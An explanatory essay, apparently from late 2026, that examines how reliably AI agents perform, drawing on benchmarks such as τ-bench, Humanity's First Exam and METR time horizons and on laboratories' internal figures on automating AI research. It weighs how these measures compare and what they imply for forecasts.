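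Reinforcement learning can reduce a model's occasional failures. If the model always fails at a task, there are no successes to reinforce, so the laboratory has to supply something new, such as worked examples or a better tool.

In practice, researchers run each task several times and count the successes. Pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, 35 of the 70 possible sets of four runs contain no failure, so its pass^4 on that task is 50%.

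### Customer service as a test of consistency

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. The agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the shop was below 25%.

The original test had 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on a training method for such agents. A successor, τ²-bench, added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has to operate something, as in a technical support call. Researchers still use the original test. *CAST* (2026), a paper on another training method, reports pass^k for it.

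Other researchers later found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. A wrong key makes even a capable agent fail every time, which looks the same as a lasting weakness in the agent. Such errors may partly explain why leading models' τ-bench scores were still low in early 2026.

### Two years of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks without known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They assessed reliability with twelve measures, grouped under four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

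| Dimension | How the team tested it | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of every task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats, and tool failures at a 20% rate | Most models coped with failures and new formats, but many were still sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | The agent rated its confidence after finishing | Confidence matched average success better, but often did not separate successes from failures |
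| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and judged how serious they were | Clearly fewer violations |

The two findings on predictability are compatible. An agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its user still can't tell from those reports which tasks to check. Agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

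Rabanser and colleagues averaged the first three dimensions into one reliability score and reported safety separately so that averaging would not hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

It would be a mistake to conclude that people can rely on agents for no more tasks than they could two years earlier. For each task, the team measured consistency of outcome as:

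C = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it three times in five, its score therefore falls from 1 to 0.04, even though the agent has become more useful and its pass^k has not fallen.

Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula to separate reliability from ability, and they acknowledge that such choices are subjective. The formula may help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, since a weak model that always fails a task counts as consistent. The researchers suggest instead that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. The study's data cover only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, and predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.

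### Do the same questions fail each time?

*EarthRecord* (2026) gives results for some newer models, tested as agents that use satellite images to answer questions about changes in land. Each model tried 226 of the questions three times, which shows whether its failures recur, although the questions are not especially easy. The table shows results for four of the 12 models, with averages calculated from the counts.

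| Model | Right all three times | Right once or twice | Never right | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 | 89% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 154 | 49 | 23 | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 166 | 20 | 40 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 | 40% |

DeepSeek Flash has a higher average than GPT-6.1 Terra, but it answered only 68% of questions correctly all three times, compared with 73% for GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Terra is therefore the better choice for a user who needs the right answer every time.

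The 20 questions that Opus 5.5 never got right account for about four-fifths of its wrong answers. The six leading models had mixed results on only 11 to 28 questions each, so asking them again would have fixed few of their failures. Three runs can't prove that a failure is permanent, though, because a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would fail it three times in a row 73% of the time.

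Rewording a question is a harder test than repeating it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gave 21 models different wordings of 902 school-level arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The median model scored 93.8%, but success on about a fifth of the problems depended on the wording. Of the problems it failed in their original form, it solved 64% in at least one other wording, and of those it originally solved, it failed 18% in at least one other wording.

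These models were probably small or old. Their median score on the SimpleQA questions in the study was 2.9%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 24.9% on SimpleQA in early 2025. The study is good evidence that a model can be brittle despite a high average score, but poor evidence of how brittle the best models of late 2026 are.

### Clocks and counting

Stanford HAI reports that in early 2026 the top model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a clock-reading test, while people scored 90.1%. A year earlier, *Lost in Time* (2025) reported that all seven models tested misread 2:00, 4:00 and 5:00, although only one misread 12:00. A person who can read one of these times can read them all, so the models may have been recognising familiar pictures instead of working out the time from the hands.

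In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) thought models probably had trouble reading clocks because their training data lacked images of clocks at different times. They tested whether fine-tuning, a round of extra training on a particular task, could correct GPT-4.1. They found that models were making progress, but that the skill did not generalise well to other kinds of clocks. This is consistent with the idea that laboratories can fix a weakness by training for it, but that the fix does not extend far beyond the cases used in training.

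Trouble with clocks is part of a broader weakness in vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 perceptual abilities with 2,876 items. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models failed the same 461 items (16%) in all three runs. Counting was the clearest weakness, with scores between 4.6% and 27.5%.

When eight models all fail an item three times, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The models may share a limitation, or the answer key may be wrong, as it was in parts of τ-bench. A shared limitation is more plausible for counting, where scores stayed low even as overall accuracy rose. But each model also has some strengths and weaknesses of its own. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

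### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google released Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026 to measure how reliably models do elementary tasks. They began with mistakes that people had shared on social media and identified 23 basic skills that these mistakes involved, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following a format. They wrote new questions that each tested one skill. Reviewers kept a question only if it was easy to explain, if people could solve it without special knowledge, and if a leading model's failure would look absurd.

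Each question then became the basis for a family of four closely related questions. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families, covering 20 of the skills. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, a news report, that 316 of the questions include a picture and 228 are text only. Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that laboratories can't train models on them.

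The main score is family pass^4. To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The best five of the 18 models averaged 85.8% on this measure, compared with 96% to 98% on a single try. Their individual scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

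If a model had an independent 3% chance of failing each attempt, it would pass only 61% of families (0.97 to the 16th power). The best models did much better, failing about 19 of the 136 families on average, so their mistakes must cluster in certain families. GPT-6.2 Astra failed about ten. But the models did not fail the same problems every time, since all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success in four attempts.

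Kelly and colleagues use the difference between the two scores to separate missing ability from unreliable use of it. The difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. The difference probably overstates the models' ability, because one success may be a guess. A model that guesses among four plausible answers to a counting question will be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time.

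Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path made up 31%, and miscounting objects 23%. The 73% is partly due to 58% of the exam's questions containing pictures, but these figures still imply that a picture question was at least twice as likely to be answered incorrectly as a text question.

More reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, plausibly because the chain of thought can only use what the model has taken from the picture. If the model misses a mug when counting mugs, thinking longer won't correct the total. The best models' remaining weakness on easy questions therefore seems to come more from misreading images than from poor logic, and reasoning training does little to improve how they read images.

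### Questions chosen because a model failed them

Kelly and colleagues also required at least one error in 20 answers before a question could start a family. In May and June 2026, they asked each of five models every candidate question four times: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

This filter makes the exam useful for comparing models, but the scores don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions. If every model had a 99.9% chance of answering a question correctly, the question would survive the filter only 2% of the time, compared with 46% if the chance were 97%. Questions that models almost never miss are therefore much rarer on the exam than in everyday use, and a model that fails 3% of the exam probably fails a much smaller share of everyday easy questions.

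The way questions were selected also complicates comparisons over time. Some questions got into the exam because of a single unlucky answer, and a model would do better on those at the next attempt without having improved, so high scores in November on questions that models got wrong in May are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Rerunning the five original models on the finished exam and comparing them with their successors would remove this problem.

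The choice of models could affect the ranking. A question that only Google's models or only Anthropic's models found hard had eight chances to produce an error, while one that only OpenAI's model found hard had four. The exam may therefore contain fewer questions that are hard for OpenAI's models in particular, which would give a small advantage to OpenAI, whose models came first and second.

Google is running a public competition until 15 December for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. The winning questions will be weak evidence of whether such failures are becoming less common, because a large crowd can find even rare ones. The share of all submitted questions that models get wrong would be better evidence, especially if Google repeated the competition with later models.

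### How consistent are people?

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, a much lower standard than every person succeeding every time. Someone who makes a random slip on 1% of easy questions has an 85% chance of giving 16 right answers in a row, about the same as the best five models' average family pass^4 of 85.8%. That average does not by itself show that models are less consistent than people.

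People score well below 100% on other easy tests. At the human score of 90.1% on ClockBench, a person whose mistakes were random would read four clocks in a row correctly only 66% of the time. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and common-sense problems in text, nine people averaged 83.7%. The best model tested, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. The SimpleBench website used to state that people beat every model tested, but its team has since crossed that claim out. Expert judgement varies too. In METR's code-review study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

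People have an advantage when a question is repeated word for word, because they usually remember their first answer and repeat it, while a model normally starts afresh each time. A person's answers may therefore agree only because of memory, so the repetition measures something different in people. A fairer comparison would ask people the four related questions in a family several days apart and require all four answers to be right.

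## Famous proofs and uneven research work, autumn 2026

AI systems settled decades-old mathematical problems in the same weeks that leading models lost marks for miscounting objects in pictures. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so a fast way to do this is very unlikely to exist.

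On 23 November Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula has about 2.4 billion billion terms when written out in full, but a shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Work with AI that month also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out.

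These successes were part of a wider pattern. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Because djbinder chose the problems by mentions, the count does not come from picking out AI's successes.

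### Originality and persistence

The proofs are strong evidence that language models can do more than rearrange what people have already written. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson recounts that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Most of AI's successes did not come from finding a single counterexample. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

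The famous proofs are weaker evidence that models can be relied on to persist with a job. Every step of a long proof must be correct, but a laboratory can start again as often as it likes and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had one chance in a thousand of producing a valid proof, 5,000 independent attempts would have a 99% chance of producing at least one, and a proof-checking program could pick it out. Proving a theorem therefore requires a high pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds), not a high pass^k (the chance that all k succeed). An agent that updates a company's payment system may get only one attempt, with no program to confirm that the result is right.

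Proofs without a formal version also take work to check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more that day and made further fixes later in the month. These corrections are few for such a large release, but they show that an AI system can produce major mathematics and still make a mistake a careful student might catch.

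AI research is a useful comparison because it mixes work that can be checked with work that depends on judgement. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but somebody has to decide which change is worth trying and whether an experiment supports the conclusion drawn from it. Several laboratories and METR published measurements of this work in autumn 2026.

### METR's harder tasks

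METR's original time-horizon tasks had become too short and too easy for the best models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results on a new set. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which means they would grow tenfold in a year. At the seven-month doubling time from its first study, they would grow only about threefold.

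Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but were still weaker there. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then judged.

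On the second task, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These results can both be true if the bar is a minimum standard of competence and a useful evaluation has to meet a higher one.

The result is particularly relevant to hopes of automating safety research, since designing evaluations is part of that research. It is much less precise than a time horizon. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no units, so we can't compare its speed with that of progress in coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

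METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a new way to measure how much models help researchers. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times.

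This design avoids a problem that spoiled METR's follow-up study, in which programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. In the pilot, participants could not choose the task, and none had to work without AI. However, the result compares two models, so it does not measure the total benefit of using AI. A shorter running time is also an unusually clear goal, so the pilot does not show whether Fable 5 would help as much in choosing what to study.

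### The work OpenAI's researchers delegate

A laboratory's own records cover a wider range of tasks, including badly specified ones. For its report *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI grouped the tasks that researchers gave to coding agents by the estimated time a person would need. An AI agent then classified whether each task had succeeded, based on the evidence it found, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

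Leaving out uncertain cases can make a reported success rate quite inaccurate. Suppose agents clearly succeed on 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail on 40 and leave 20 unresolved. The reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Outcomes are probably uncertain more often for work that calls for judgement, so the published rates may mainly describe the checkable part of the work researchers delegate.

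OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. The Rundown AI gives its main results, which count only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The figures understate what an agent and a researcher can do together, because tasks in which a person stepped in would not count towards the unaided rate. In the six months before the September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

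The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so better agents and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the rates. Suppose agents always finish 80% of one kind of three-hour task and 20% of another. If the easier kind grew from 5% of the tasks to 43%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, especially since agents also made big gains on fixed tests in the same period. The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, and if they also chose more ambitious tasks within each time range, the figures would understate the improvement.

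According to the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a trained model.

Models have had the most practice in programming, and a program can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs, so a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work does not explain this contrast. Complex inference tasks may take longer than checking a training run, or depend more on how the rest of a large system works. To separate these causes, OpenAI would need to compare tasks of equal length from the two categories.

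In its September report, OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, using a scheme developed by Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August it had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Staff reported that agents were very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help colleagues with their experiments. Attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements.

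### Why researchers use agents that often fail

OpenAI's researchers used agents heavily despite these failure rates. The median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at public prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. By then, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure activity rather than results, but they suggest that agents can be worth using even when they are unreliable.

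Whether an agent is worth using depends mainly on how long its work takes to check. For example, an agent might finish a three-hour task 46% of the time, with a researcher doing the whole task by hand whenever it fails. If checking the agent's work takes 20 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes, and saves roughly an hour. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. An agent with the same success rate on both can therefore be very helpful for code with good tests but a waste of time for an ambiguous analysis.

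In interviews for OpenAI's November report, the researchers criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", a common term for plausible but poor output. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in return for three months of access to frontier agents.

The interviews also suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas. OpenAI had sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, they said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. This is only testimony, and people may disagree about who deserves credit for an idea that came out of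 many exchanges with an agent. Still, it makes it less plausible that AI is permanently unoriginal in AI research, just as the proofs do for mathematics.

### What Anthropic and Google measure

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This is Anthropic's main figure, and it measures something different from OpenAI's. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a human, and relies partly on Claude to rate them.

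Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are not directly comparable. OpenAI's figure is a success rate among tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, while Anthropic's is a share of all the work. If a laboratory delegated half its work and agents led half of that successfully, Anthropic's method would give 25%. If the laboratory then delegated everything, the figure would double even if agents were no more reliable. Anthropic's definition also allows supervision, whereas OpenAI's unaided rate excludes tasks in which a person stepped in.

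Google gave a third set of figures in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, the document that describes the model's abilities and limits. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these figures and OpenAI's to estimate the longest real research task that agents could finish with 80% reliability. His ratios imply a limit of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

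| Source | What it measures | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Length of checkable task that the best public models finish half the time | Up to 27 hours (November) |
| OpenAI | Share of delegated tasks, 2 to 4 hours long, that agents finish unaided | 46% (October) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that Claude leads under supervision | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI and Google, as analysed by Naam | Length of real research task that agents finish 80% of the time | About 12 and 9 minutes |

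METR also had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate does not show whether less clearly defined research also sped up. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

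The estimate had a large effect on forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, understood METR to attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

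All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. One of their methods extends the recent growth in Anthropic's automation figures and gives a date in late 2027. It assumes the remaining work will become automatable as quickly as the work Claude already leads. If agents took over the most clearly defined tasks first, the rest would be harder to automate, and the growth would slow. On the other hand, the method leaves out the possibility that automation will speed up progress.

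### Benchmark horizons and internal horizons

Naam argues that such forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. Not every model the laboratories used had a METR time horizon, so he predicted horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general index of benchmark results. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as Google's. The corresponding ratios for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's original scenario of very fast progress, were 111 and 114.

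Naam also gives larger ratios, which compare the laboratories' records with the best model available at the start of September instead of a matching model. The best model's predicted 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The matched ratios are fairer, because the larger ones also include the difference between the best model and the ones researchers were using.

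OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. This assumes that typical tasks in the two ranges take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that success follows the same kind of curve as on METR's tasks. In March the odds of success were about 0.30 for the shorter tasks (23% success against 77% failure) and 0.15 for the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. If the same pattern holds for even shorter tasks, the success rate would be 50% at about 51 minutes and 80% at about 13 minutes.

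The same calculation for October gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to Naam's estimate. Between March and October, the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold but the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam similarly found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The 80% figures are fragile, though, because they are extrapolated from success rates of 46% or lower. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper, and the estimated 80% horizon would have nearly doubled to 28 minutes. OpenAI's figures for shorter tasks would give a much better estimate than a curve fitted to two points.

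The gap also looks larger at 80% reliability than at 50%. METR's longest 50% horizon, 27 hours, is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI's tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it has been for recent models, the best public model's would be about 5.4 hours, or 20 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The models in these comparisons are not matched. In OpenAI's records, success falls relatively slowly as tasks get longer, so the fitted curve implies that agents also fail many short tasks. Missing context or unclear requests could cause this, since they can spoil a ten-minute job as easily as a long one.

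### Objections to the comparison

One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. It summarises many benchmarks, and converting it to hours adds error to horizons that are already uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less robust, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people's working times would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter.

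An error of that size could reduce Naam's ratio for OpenAI from 33 to about 14, or raise it to about 76. Accounting for failed human attempts made METR's horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would widen the gap, and none of these adjustments comes close to removing it.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI, and its agents could therefore handle much longer real tasks. This would not change the ratio for OpenAI, which compares OpenAI's own models on two kinds of task. To make up a 33-fold difference, Anthropic would also need a lead of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's current pace, and the two companies' latest models are close on most public tests. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's. He calls Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible and wants laboratories to compete in openness. Until Anthropic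 publishes such data, neither side of the argument can show how long a real task Anthropic's agents can finish.

The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a flawed idea work or to use a system it cannot access. METR tries to avoid such tasks, but they occur in any real workplace, and even a better agent could not complete them. If 15% of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the October success rates on the possible ones would be 54% and 41%. The rough calculation would then give an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, twice as long as before. Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

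A larger problem may be that the two data sets measure human time differently. METR timed people who were new to each task, and on METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's September report gives only the time "a human would take" and does not specify how well that person knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the company's code well, a task it counts as 12 minutes might take METR's testers between 1 and 3.5 hours, and the 33-fold ratio would shrink to between about 2 and 7. This adjustment is an upper limit on what familiarity could explain, because some research tasks need little knowledge of a particular project.

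Ratios of horizons are also an unreliable measure of differences in ability. Both of Naam's internal horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for models. If research tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement could raise the 80% horizon from 10 to 30 minutes, which would cut the ratio by two-thirds. A horizon could also stay at around 12 minutes for a while and then lengthen quickly.

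Naam is right that we cannot treat a benchmark horizon as the length of real research task an agent can finish. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check. But the figure of 33 depends on a converted index, an extrapolated success curve and a comparison of human hours that may not be of the same kind. Forecasts of future progress also need not be wrong by the same factor. If both horizons doubled at the same rate, real work would lag behind benchmarks by a fixed number of months, whatever the ratio between them.

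### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how soon AI transforms society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities of models.

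There is strong evidence of a gap between AI systems' performance on proofs and on other research work. They proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Whether the gap is growing depends on how we measure it.

The gap between AI performance on METR's tasks and on real research tasks probably grew during 2026, measured by time horizons. Rough estimates from OpenAI's records put the 50% horizon at 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The horizon grew 2.6-fold over those seven months, while METR's 3.6-month doubling time would have given almost a fourfold increase. In March, OpenAI's agents were about as good at real research tasks as the best model had been at METR's tasks a year earlier. By October, they were nearly 18 months behind. A change in the mix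 of delegated tasks could easily produce a difference of this size, so this is only weak evidence that the gap grew.

However, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, for which people judge complete freelance projects, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations also improved. But comparing these gains with mathematics scores would be misleading because many mathematics tests were already saturated.

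Kapoor and his colleagues' division also combines two differences that can occur separately. A task can be open-ended because nobody can easily check the result, or because its instructions are unclear and it depends on a large, unfamiliar system. OpenAI's complex inference tasks seem to be open-ended for the second reason, since programs can test much of the code. If so, laboratories might improve agents' performance on them by giving the agents better access to context and more realistic practice environments. Designing a useful evaluation is more clearly open-ended for the first reason, because even experts may not know for months whether the evaluation measured the right thing.

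Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He added that a fuller understanding would need much more work. A direct test of the "growing" claim would give each new generation of agents the same set of real research requests, with the same access to code and colleagues. Experts would then judge the results without knowing which model had done the work. OpenAI's records come closest to such a test, but its researchers choose new tasks every month.
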